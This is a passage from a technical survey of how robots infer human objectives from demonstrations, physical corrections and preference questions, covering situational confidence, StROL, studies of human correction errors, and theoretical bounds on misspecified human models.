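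One possible way to infer what a person wants is to look at how she decides as well as what she decides. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has both of the remaining tens, but he has been betting as though he does. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and be trusting the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by losing. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet the call is consistent with both.

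If an observer could see that Alice calculates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, the observer could conclude that she wants the money. If she calculates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she wants to lose. But the observer has to know which process in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. In practice, it would help to watch other hands, such as one in which she knew what Bob held, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who interpret those hands are already using normative assumptions.

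Several methods already contain such assumptions. Calibrating a person's errors on tasks with known rewards assumes that she adopts the assigned reward and pursues it the same way she pursues her own aims. Work on learning people's biases from data assumes that they plan fairly well. A robot that scores movements only by height, tilt and path length also excludes most of the degenerate pairs, because no weighting of those features gives a reward of 1 for whatever the user does.

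A restriction that excludes absurd objectives can also exclude the real one. For example, the user who pushes the arm sideways to protect her laptop has an aim that is not on the robot's list of possible objectives.

### Confidence that some objective fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether any objective it can represent explains the person's input. The robot keeps the noisy-optimal model but infers β together with θ instead of using a fixed β. If some θ explains the input well, that θ with a high β is the most probable combination. If none does, the person looks almost random under every θ, and a low β is most probable for each. The researchers call β in this role the robot's situational confidence.

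Because only the product of β and θ affects the probabilities, this works only if θ has a fixed length. For example, these descriptions of a person are identical:

| θ | Length of θ | β |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 0.1 |

If θ were 50 times longer, a β of 0.1 would look like low confidence even though the model would predict the same reliable choices as it did with a β of 5. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict θ to vectors of length 1, so that its direction describes how the person trades the features off and β alone describes how consistently her input follows those tradeoffs. The size of β still depends on the designer's units for the features, so Bobu and colleagues recommend using simulated examples to decide which values count as low.

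A robot that estimates situational confidence can stop and ask what the person meant, or disregard her input and carry on, if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. It can also keep the full posterior and choose the plan with the highest average reward. At β = 0, her input carries no information, so the robot continues as it did before she intervened.

### Twelve people demonstrate with a coffee cup

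To test the idea on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, over a laptop. The robot measured the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from the laptop. The researchers approximated the choice set with 1,500 sampled movements. They gave the same prior probability to each of the 171 combinations of 19 directions for θ and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

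| What participants tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Typical result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right θ, high β | Right θ, fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every θ | Low β for every θ |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, or low β for every θ | Low β, with a slight lean towards avoiding the laptop |
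| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several θ plausible | Right θ, fairly high β |

In the laptop task, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The most probable β, which measures how closely people followed the best available objective, was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two participants had brought the cup too close to the laptop. The robot still became more certain that avoiding the laptop was the aim. That certainty comes from the posterior over θ, which measures how clearly this objective beats the others, so it can rise even as β falls.

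When participants tried to protect their own bodies, the method gave the right warning. From the second starting position, however, some paths that avoided the body also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot attributed those paths to the laptop with high confidence. Its confidence was correctly low when participants' paths did not avoid the laptop. Whether the robot detected the missing feature therefore depended on the route a participant happened to take.

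The table task failed in the opposite way. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best movement was to lower the cup immediately to just above the table and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seems a natural way to carry out the instruction but scored poorly on this feature. One demonstration was often too few to identify the right feature, but twelve were enough.

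### Estimating confidence from one push

A robot cannot compute a full posterior while someone is pushing its arm, so for corrections Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that estimates β before θ. It compares the effort the person used with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the features. If she wanted to change a feature the robot measures, her push should have changed it efficiently. If much of her force did something else, she may have been aiming at something the robot does not measure.

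They measure effort as squared force, and assume that the person first decides how she wants the features to change and then chooses a push. All pushes that produce the same features have the same reward, so the reward cancels from the noisy-optimal formula and only effort remains. With a Laplace approximation for the sum over pushes, the log-likelihood is, apart from terms without β,

(k/2) × log β − β × λ × (actual effort − least effort for the same effect),

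where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push and λ is the weight on her effort. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = k / (2λ × (actual effort − least effort for the same effect)).

Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and a straight downward push of one unit of force would have lowered the cup as far as the user did. The least effort is 1.0. If she also pushed about 0.7 units sideways, her effort was 1.5, and β = 2 / (2 × 0.5) = 2. If she pushed two units sideways, her effort was 5.0, and β = 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25. The cup came down by the same amount in both cases, but in the second she was probably trying to change something other than its height.

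The formula gives an infinite β for a push that wastes no effort at all, and an estimate based on one push is necessarily rough. Bobu and colleagues therefore don't rely on its absolute size. They collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew for each push whether the robot had the relevant feature. From these they estimated how often each value of β occurs when the robot can explain a push and when it can't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it can explain a new one. This probability scales the basic update:

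new θ = old θ + α × (probability that the push is explicable) × ΔΦ,

where α is the step size and ΔΦ is the change in features, as before. Suppose that α = 0.5 and the user's push changes closeness to the table by 0.6. The basic update adds 0.30 to that weight. If a β of 2 made the push 90% likely to be explicable, the robot would add 0.27, and if a β of 0.25 made it 10% likely, it would add only 0.03. In the full method, the probability also depends on how large the change in features is and how well the new θ accounts for it, so θ appears on both sides and the robot solves the equation numerically.

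Unlike the one-feature rule, which always attributes a push to some feature, this rule can leave all the weights almost unchanged. Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues also estimate β separately for each feature.

### The user study of corrections

The researchers calibrated with pushes from 12 people, who each corrected specified features of a movement that the robot repeated without learning. Estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the features it knew, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

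Another 12 people then corrected a robot that did learn. It carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants tried every task with both a fixed β, which always applied the full update, and an estimated β. They didn't know how either method worked. The researchers showed them the desired movement first, and measured regret as the difference in features between that movement and the robot's final one.

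| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not think the robot completed the task or understood them better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that lacks a feature cannot learn to adjust it, and the method can at most avoid making something else worse. When the robot had the feature, the study found no sign that caution had a downside, although the lack of a significant difference among 12 participants does not rule one out.

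The method also needs preparation that a household robot might not get. Bobu and colleagues had to collect labelled pushes to tune another setting, the assumed spread of feature changes from a push the robot can't explain. If this setting is much too high or much too low, the robot treats every push as explicable and applies the full update. They could not yet automate this calibration.

### When a missing feature looks like noise

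Bobu and colleagues consider the biggest limitation of their method to be that mild misspecification can look like slight noise. If the true objective lies just outside the robot's list, some objective θ on the list will explain the input fairly well, and β will be only a little lower than usual. A designer who adds features to prevent misspecification makes any that remains harder to detect, because with enough features some combination will fit almost any single push. Only many varied inputs can reveal the problem, since a wrong objective that explains one push is unlikely to explain all of them.

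The method also cannot determine why β is low. The robot may lack a feature, or it may have the right features but the wrong model of how people behave. A clumsy user who wants the cup lower and a precise user who wants it away from her laptop might both produce a push with β = 0.25. Ignoring the push is harmless for the second user, but the first has to push again, and if she is always clumsy, the robot may never act on her corrections.

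Situational confidence also fails to catch some systematic errors, because it measures whether an objective fits the push, and an unintended change can fit well. If a user's downward pushes consist mostly of tilting, she is changing the tilt efficiently, so the robot may assign a high β to the one feature she did not mean to change.

The method also needs the normative assumptions that β is never negative and that people avoid wasting effort. These are much weaker than a full model of someone's biases, but if a person enjoyed pushing the robot hard, the method couldn't explain her behavior, whatever she wanted the robot to do.

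### Reshaping the learning rule

A robot that ignores unclear pushes may learn nothing from a user whose pushes are all unclear. Mehta and colleagues raise this objection to situational confidence. They designed StROL, which adds a learned correction to the update rule, to keep learning from such users. They treat the robot's estimate of θ as a moving point that should settle at the true weights, θ*, and ask which pushes bring it closer.

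Write e for the current error, θ* − θ, and g for the direction of the update, so that θ moves by α × g. The error shrinks if |e − αg|² < |e|², which simplifies to

α²|g|² − 2α(e·g) < 0.

The update must therefore point roughly towards the true weights and not overshoot them too far. In the earlier example with true weights (0.5, 0), the user's two tilted pushes moved the estimate from (0, 0) to (0.30, 0.125) and then to (0.50, 0.21). The length of the error fell from 0.50 to 0.24 and then to 0.21. If she repeated the second push, the estimate would reach (0.70, 0.295) and the error would grow to 0.36. Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that reduce the error the basin of attraction, and StROL is designed to enlarge it.

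StROL corrects g with a neural network, which the researchers train in advance on simulated pushes, with true weights drawn from the designer's prior. Training makes the left side of the inequality, summed over all the pushes, as negative as possible. The correction can be no longer than g, so it can cancel an update, double it or deflect it, but can't reverse it.

The StROL paper compared its method with the basic update, the one-feature rule and situational confidence on 250 simulated drivers and 100 simulated users of a robot arm. In training, the pushes had random errors but no systematic ones.

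| Simulated people | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | StROL better than all three | StROL better than all three |
| 50% noise and 50% systematic bias | No clear advantage | StROL better than all three |
| True weights from an unexpected prior | Similar to the others | Similar to the others |

StROL tolerated kinds of errors it had not encountered in training, at least with the robot arm, but its advantage disappeared when people wanted something its prior did not cover. This suggests that much of its strength comes from its prior over which objectives are likely. If only two objectives are plausible, a robot can interpret even a very inaccurate push as evidence for one of them.

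In one study, 12 participants taught a real robot arm three ways of carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher. StROL led to lower regret and less correction time than the one-feature rule and situational confidence (p < 0.05), and participants found it more intuitive to teach. With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections. StROL's prior included the objectives for only two of the three tasks, and the reported averages combine all three, so they do not show how well StROL handled the task that its prior left out.

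These results do not show that StROL should replace situational confidence. The three other rules had every feature of the task, so the simulations did not test the problem that situational confidence was meant to detect. StROL cannot signal that none of its objectives fits. If the correction were too strong, it could pull the estimate towards expected objectives and prevent a user from teaching an unusual one. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the robot could estimate how close to optimal the user is and weaken the correction for good teachers, which would combine the two ideas.

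### Asking when the evidence leaves the objective open

A robot that is unsure what the person wants can also ask her which of two movements she prefers. Her answers are part of her behaviour, so they can't rule out the pair (−p, −R), in which she is anti-rational, has the opposite preferences and picks the movement she likes less. But if the robot assumes she usually picks what she prefers, a well-chosen question can fill gaps that her demonstrations left.

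Merker and colleagues observe that people who demonstrate a task cannot attend to everything at once. Someone who carefully keeps a cup of coffee away from the laptop may give little thought to how close it passes to a person. A learner that assumes equal care throughout will infer that the demonstrator doesn't mind the cup passing close to people. Their robot therefore divides its features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left open and those irrelevant to the task. It detects the open features by how much they vary across the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones.

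The robot then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the open ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. Next, it chooses the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about θ the most. For example, if two candidates for θ are equally likely and both predict that the person will pick movement A with 95% probability, her answer carries no information about which is right. If one predicts A with 95% probability and the other with 5%, her answer provides on average about 0.71 of the one bit needed to identify the right one. Because the robot is now unsure only about the open features, it asks her to compare movements that differ in those features.

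In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a cup, the edited beliefs led to 13.0% higher reward than standard question-asking after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task with two open features. In the study with 12 participants, the edited beliefs significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), separately from the benefit of telling people which feature to concentrate on. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in an earlier group that gave corrective demonstrations, but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

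The approach depends on a correct diagnosis. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for an open one, it throws away good evidence and does worse until the user's answers make up for the loss. In the user study, the researchers supplied the correct division of features, so the results do not show how often the robot's own diagnosis would mislead it with real demonstrators. The robot also needs a list of candidate features before it can ask about them. A user who cares about something missing from the list would have to choose between two movements whose differences do not matter to her, and a low β might be the only sign that the robot was asking about the wrong thing.

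## How people err when they correct, and whether experts do better

A learner can treat mistakes as random noise, model their causes, or look out for feedback that none of its objectives explains. The best approach depends partly on how people really err, but many of the experiments described so far used simulated people, whose errors the researchers chose. Researchers studying real people can look for two patterns that purely random errors would not produce. They can change one thing about the situation and see whether a whole group's feedback shifts in the same direction, or they can check whether a person's errors on one task predict her errors on another.

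### One goal and two beliefs about the ground

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, gave 211 people the same goal but different information about the world. Participants helped a character plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into a hole. The researchers told a random subset that the ground was safe and the rest that it was slippery. Models of false belief assume that such information changes people's feedback. Shaheen and colleagues, who presented the trial at the IJCAI-ECAI conference in August 2026, describe it as the first comprehensive test of that assumption for tasks involving a sequence of decisions.

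The best route depends on whether the ground is slippery. To compute ideal routes, the researchers gave 10 points for the cookie and took away 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. On stable ground Elfie never slips, so a short route along the edge of a hole is fine. On slippery ground, Elfie has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole from any tile next to it, so each step along the edge loses about 33 points on average. A detour of several steps loses far fewer.

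Suppose a participant believes the ground is slippery and takes a route that avoids the edges but is four steps longer, which loses her four points. The learner, however, assumes she knows the ground is stable. If she cared only about steps and falls, the noisy-optimal model with β = 1 would then give her choice a probability of about 2%. The learner will therefore treat a dislike of the edges themselves as the more likely explanation, and will avoid them even where everyone knows they are safe.

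People's beliefs can change when they watch what happens, so participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. They first saw pictures of grass and ice, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to maps of one or the other. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along an edge and on one away from the edges, and then drew a route themselves. This gave the researchers a baseline for each person's beliefs and behaviour. Participants then read that the ground was either stable or extremely slippery. The text did not recommend a route, because the researchers did not want people simply to follow orders.

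After rating the edge route again, participants played three games in random order, with five scored maps in each. In the comparison game, they chose between a route suited to stable ground and one suited to slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to new positions. In the off-switch game, they could place up to five obstacles. Each obstacle interrupted the plan and made the computer find a new route from that point.

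The researchers scored the resulting routes by

(distance from stable-ground routes + 125 − distance from slippery-ground routes) / 2.

They measured distance with dynamic time warping, which matches corresponding points on two paths even if one path reaches them sooner. 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that follows the perimeter of the map. If the two ideal routes are that far apart, following the stable-ground route exactly scores 0 and following the slippery-ground route scores 125.

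A mediation analysis then split the effect of the instruction into the part that passed through perceived risk and the part that did not. The estimates are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower perceived risk or routes more suited to stable ground.

| Estimate | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" text on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
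| Effect of the text through perceived risk | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Effect of the text by other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Adding it to the last row gives a total effect of about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Perceived risk accounts for about 56% of that total on grass and 33% on ice. The mediated effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map, and there was no significant evidence that any of the effects depended on the type of feedback. So a designer who suspects that users misunderstand the world can't count on avoiding the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

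The total effect rests on random assignment, but its division into two parts is less certain because the researchers randomised the text rather than the belief. A cautious person might both rate the edge as riskier and choose longer routes, which would make belief look more influential than it is. The baseline measurements reduce this problem but may not remove it. The part of the effect that didn't come through belief could reflect people doing what they thought the text implied, or the limits of measuring a belief with one five-point question. Shaheen and colleagues also mention that planning for dangerous ground may have been harder.

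The trial does not show how much worse a learned reward would be, because Shaheen and colleagues did not infer a reward from the feedback. It also doesn't show how often people hold false beliefs of this size, since the researchers supplied the beliefs and made them as different as possible. The participants' average age was 20, about 81% were undergraduates, and only 3.3%, or about seven people, were professionals.

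In one sense, the participants did not err. They had only the pictures and the text as evidence about the ground, and they acted sensibly on what they had read. A learner that modeled them as planning for some other ground would be mistaken. Still, their feedback shifted systematically.

Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the robot would always correct such beliefs. Someone who thinks the edge is dangerous may stop the robot whenever it gets close, and so never find out that the edge is safe.

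### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

How often a robot succeeds can also change the errors people make when correcting it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without correction, the good robot would have succeeded in 75% of them and the bad robot in 25%. The robot moved directly to its goal, exaggerated its movement to make the goal obvious, or moved misleadingly at first. Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of success rate and motion.

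| Published average | Good robot | Bad robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The first two are the opposite of what Wang and colleagues predicted, which was that people would trust the good robot and overlook its failures. They suggest that people instead hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

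However, the rows of the table are inconsistent. The bad robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those and left 98% of its 16 successes alone, about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures, not 4.1%. For the good robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, not 7.1%. If we swap the two columns in the first two rows, we get 3.7% for the good robot and 8.5% for the bad one, which is close to the published 4.1% and 7.1% if those are swapped too. The labels of the two robots may therefore be swapped in this analysis, in which case the original prediction was right. The published averages are not enough to settle this.

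Whichever way round the labels should be, people's mistakes depended on how well the robot had been doing. This matters for a learner that treats the absence of a correction as approval. In the first column of the table, people left 90.2% of successes and 2.8% of failures uncorrected, so an uncorrected attempt multiplies the odds of success by about 32, compared with only about 9 in the second column. A correction multiplies the odds of failure by about 10 in the first column and 44 in the second. A learner with one fixed β for the supervisor would interpret an uncorrected attempt the same way in both cases.

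Harder pushes in the study also tended to be slightly more precise, as expected under the usual assumption that people balance the quality of a correction against the effort of making it. This link between force and precision was significantly weaker for the bad robot when it exaggerated its movements than when it moved directly, so a learner that takes extra force as a sign of extra precision would be less reliable in that case. But this analysis treats about 1,950 corrections as independent although they came from only 60 people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results look more certain than they are.

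### Personal styles of correction

Some errors vary from person to person but stay much the same from one task to the next. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, studied such errors with 34 people and a simulated car. Participants watched 12 prepared drives in which the car tried to reach an orange ball. They continuously turned a steering wheel to the angle they thought the car should be using, but the car did not respond. The researchers compared these angles with the ones a path planner and a steering controller would have produced.

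Some people turned the wheel too far and others not far enough. Some turned too late and others too early. These habits can look like random error if a researcher examines only the average error. Suppose one bend requires turning the wheel 30 degrees to the left and another requires 30 degrees to the right, and someone turns 20% too far each time. She is 6 degrees too far left on the first bend and 6 degrees too far right on the second, so her average error is zero. But she will make the same mistake every time she meets the left-hand bend, so repetition will not bring her closer to the right angle.

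A late reaction has a similar effect. Her steering angle is too small at the start of a bend and too large when the road straightens out. The two errors may cancel over the whole bend, but a car that copies her angles will still turn too late.

The method in the 2021 study uses a neural network to predict the difference between a person's angle and the right one. Its inputs are the angles she gave around that moment and an "embedding", a short list of numbers that describes her style. The network learns these numbers from drives where the right angles are known. Adding the predicted difference to her angle gives a corrected angle. On a drive held out of training, this improved people's angles by 63%. The embeddings were strongly correlated with how far people over- or under-corrected (−0.69) and how early or late they reacted (0.70).

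*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with more people and then let the car learn from the corrected angles. The researchers trained the network on 76 participants and tested it on 42 others, for whom it learned only a new embedding. The angles improved by 55% for the first group and 37.6% for the second. The second figure better indicates how the method would work for a new user, but it may still be optimistic because the researchers measured it on the same set of drives they used to learn each person's embedding.

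The 42 participants then each used three methods to teach the car a new task, driving to the ball without hitting obstacles. In behavioural cloning, the car copies complete demonstrations. In DAgger, a well-known alternative, the car drives by itself while the person indicates what it should be doing, and the car then retrains on everything it has collected. MIND MELD works like DAgger but first corrects the person's angles.

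| Method | Average final distance from the ball | How often MIND MELD reached the ball, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MIND MELD | 20.4 | – |
| DAgger | 24.8 | 2.1 times as often |
| Behavioural cloning | 28.2 | 2.6 times as often |

MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted later (correlation 0.36, p = 0.017), as we'd expect if part of the benefit came from removing a consistent delay. Participants also found MIND MELD less work to teach than DAgger, even though they gave both the same kind of feedback.

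A correction learned on some drives helped on a different task, which is good evidence that people's errors are partly predictable. It is weaker evidence that the personal part of the correction matters. The network receives the angles a person gave before and after each moment, so it could also improve them by smoothing out random jitter or removing a delay that everyone shares. The comparison with DAgger does not separate these benefits from the effect of the embedding. A version that used the same correction for everyone would test the personal part more directly.

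The car in these experiments learned how to steer, not what people wanted, so the gains don't show that a learned reward became more accurate. The method also counts every departure from the planner's route as a mistake. The 2021 study notes that one driver might prefer the scenic route and another the fastest. If drivers could choose their own goals, the network would correct the first driver's preference as if it were a steering error.

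### Three measures of an expert's consistency

Whether experts give better feedback depends on what a study measures. Researchers can show an expert the same case twice, show one case to two experts, or give an expert a known objective and see how well she carries it out. Different causes of error affect these measures differently.

| What can go wrong | Same expert, same case twice | Two experts, same case | Expert with a known objective |
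|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Less agreement | Less agreement | Lower accuracy |
| Habit or false belief that both experts share | No change | No change | Lower accuracy |
| Experts want different things | No change | Less agreement | No change if both adopt the assigned objective |

Suppose an expert picks the option she prefers with probability p and her errors are random. If she judges the case again without remembering her first answer, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At β = 1, when the options differ by two units of reward, p is 88% and she agrees with herself 79% of the time. A researcher who observes 79% agreement can infer that p is 88% if the cases are about equally difficult and the expert chooses what she prefers more often than not.

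An expert who judges the same cases twice can agree with herself perfectly and still be inaccurate. If a habit misleads her in one case out of five, she will give the same wrong answers both times, so she agrees with herself in 100% of cases but is wrong in 20% of them. The test also overestimates how reliable she is if she remembers her first answers.

Two experts may also disagree because they want different things. For example, two supervisors might each agree with themselves 95% of the time but with each other only 70% of the time. If they wanted the same thing and made only random errors, they would also agree with each other 95% of the time. The 25-point gap must come from a stable difference between them, which could be in their habits or their values. One supervisor may care most about keeping the cup low, while the other wants it away from the laptop.

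A learner that assumed the supervisors shared one θ would treat all of this disagreement as noise. Each supervisor's agreement with themselves corresponds to a product of β and the difference in reward of about 3.6, but under the learner's assumption, their agreement with each other would correspond to a product of only about 1.5. The learner would mistake two careful supervisors with different wishes for two careless ones with the same wishes. The same difficulty arises in interpreting agreement among clinicians who grade a language model's answers, or among researchers who compare summaries. Researchers need repeated judgements by the same person to tell how much of the disagreement is noise. Even then, they can't tell a difference in values from a difference in habits.

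Researchers can identify habits as errors when they know the objective, as they did in the studies of physical correction and simulated driving. As with the calibration of β, the result may not carry over to how well an expert expresses her own wishes.

### Whether skill and practice help

There is little direct evidence on expert correctors. The participants in both user studies by Losey and colleagues were new to the robot. In the second study, 11 of the 12 had technical backgrounds, but this evidently did not prevent unintended corrections. Wang and colleagues recruited from their university community, and the MIND MELD participants were mainly students. None of these studies compared newcomers with people who had spent months or years correcting robots.

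The studies contain some evidence about short practice. Wang and colleagues found that people missed fewer necessary corrections in the second half of the session than in the first (p = 0.0095). In Losey and colleagues' first study, participants did not do significantly better on their second attempt at a task. They improved marginally with the robot that did not learn and not at all with the one that did. Losey and colleagues suggest that the robot that doesn't learn may be easier to get used to. These results concern minutes of practice, so they provide little evidence about what an experienced operator would do.

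Experience with similar tasks had at most a small effect. The 2021 study by Schrum and colleagues found no significant link between people's embeddings and their experience with video games, virtual cars or real cars. With 34 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.34 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The larger MIND MELD study did find a significant correlation with video-game experience (p = 0.038), but only because it had more participants. The correlation was 0.19 in both studies, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. It shows that people who play more games correct somewhat differently, but not that they correct better.

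Being good at a task may not make someone good at correcting a machine that performs it. DAgger learns very well from a teacher who always knows the right action, but according to Schrum and colleagues, Laskey and others showed in 2017 that it can do worse than simple copying when the teachers are human and the learner is a neural network. In the driving experiments, participants had to turn a wheel that had no effect on the car. Schrum and colleagues had expected this to feel particularly unnatural to experienced drivers, who are used to seeing the effect of their steering and adjusting to it. Their data neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

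Specific feedback seems more promising than experience alone. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot estimated how a person's demonstrations differed from good ones and told her how to improve them. This reduced people's errors on two dimensions (p < 0.001). A simulated car that learned from the improved demonstrations also did better on new tasks, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.045). Ordinary experience may not provide such information. Someone who pushes a robot arm until it behaves acceptably learns that her corrections worked in the end, but not that each came half a second late or went 20% too far.

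Experience could do more to remove false beliefs. In the trial by Shaheen and colleagues, a few sentences of text changed how risky people thought the ground was, and an operator who knows her machine well has had many chances to learn such facts. But one false statement about the robot in a training course could likewise shift the corrections of everyone who took it in the same direction. Each operator's corrections would be consistent and would match the others', so only a test against a known objective would reveal the error.

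## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the learned objective

Because people's errors depend on their beliefs, their habits and how well the robot has been doing, any model of those errors will be somewhat wrong. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as merely noisy can make a learner much less accurate, but many of the biases they simulated were strong. Theorists have proved that a slightly wrong model causes only a small error in the learned weights under some assumptions, but can lead the learner to a completely different objective under others.

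### A tiny mismatch that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, they divide the true probability that the person takes it by the probability the learner's model assigns, then take the logarithm. They average these logarithms over the actions she takes. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree.

Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the learned weights. If actions can vary continuously, then for any model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who diverges from the model by less than the tolerance in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. Yet the squared distance between that person's true weights and the learned ones is more than half the largest that the range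 of weights allows.

In their example, restated for the coffee cup, a user sets the cup's height on a slider from 0 to 1, and a single weight θ, also between 0 and 1, describes how high she likes it. Her θ is close to 0, so she mostly chooses low positions, as the noisy-optimal model predicts. However, she overrates a tiny sliver of positions at the top and chooses each of them a billion times more often than the model predicts. If the sliver is a trillionth of the slider wide, fewer than one in a thousand of her choices fall in it, so the model still describes her almost perfectly. But if the learner's only observation is a choice from the sliver, it will conclude that θ is close to 1.

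Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived for two reasons. First, the proof puts the person's bias exactly at the position the learner observed, while positions right beside it are as rare as the model predicts. It is hard to imagine anyone moving a slider or a robot arm with such a precise quirk. Second, the dataset is "likely" only in the sense that no other single position is more probable. If the learner watched her longer, it would see almost nothing but low positions.

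### When a small mismatch does little harm

Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. Under this assumption, the graph is a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The intuition is that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight increases can't become attractive again as the weight increases further. The bound is then

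expected |learned θ − θ*|² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person encounters. Here θ* is the estimate that a learner with the correct model would reach from the same data, so the bound covers the distortion from the wrong model but not the ordinary uncertainty of a small sample.

With plenty of data, the bound follows from two observations.

- The learned θ is at the top of the hill, where the model fits the data best. Because the hill curves by at least c, the average log-likelihood at θ* is lower by at least (c/2) × |learned θ − θ*|².
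- No model can fit the data better on average than the true probabilities do, and the assumed model at θ* falls short of them by exactly the divergence. The drop from the learned θ to θ* therefore can't be larger than the divergence.

Suppose a user chooses between a low and a high movement, and her true preference for the low one is 1 unit. At β = 1 the model predicts that she picks it 73% of the time, but a habit makes her pick it 80% of the time. The learner infers a preference of ln 4, or about 1.39 units, so its error is 0.39. The divergence is about 0.013. If preferences can only lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.49.

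The guarantee weakens quickly as the range of possible weights widens. If weights can lie between −5 and 5, c falls to about 0.007 and the guaranteed limit on the error rises to almost 2 units, although the actual error is still 0.39. If the weights are unbounded, c is zero and the theorem gives no limit on the error. The same happens if the options never differ in some feature, because the hill is then flat in that direction.

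Log-concavity can also fail when people plan ahead. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a learner sees the person go up, two separate ranges of θ fit what it saw, and a small mismatch between its model and the person could move its estimate from one range to the other.

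They also bound the divergence itself for two biases. If a person misjudges the probabilities of an action's outcomes by at most Δ in total, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. A similar bound for short-sighted people is proportional to the error in γ. These bounds show that the distortion disappears as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the first is 75,000 × Δ.

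### Tests with simulated and real players

The bounds are so loose that the experiments give a better idea of the size of the error. In three gridworlds, a learner inferred how much a goal was worth to a simulated person. The true value was 3, and the learner considered values from 1 to 4. Lava made the way to the goal dangerous, and a waypoint worth 1 was closer. On 30% of moves, the person moved in a direction she had not intended. People who underestimated this risk preferred the goal too strongly, while short-sighted people settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, a small divergence produced a small error in the learned value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

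In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also used, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways. The researchers stopped training others early to represent players who were still learning. Again, the error in the inferred position increased with the divergence.

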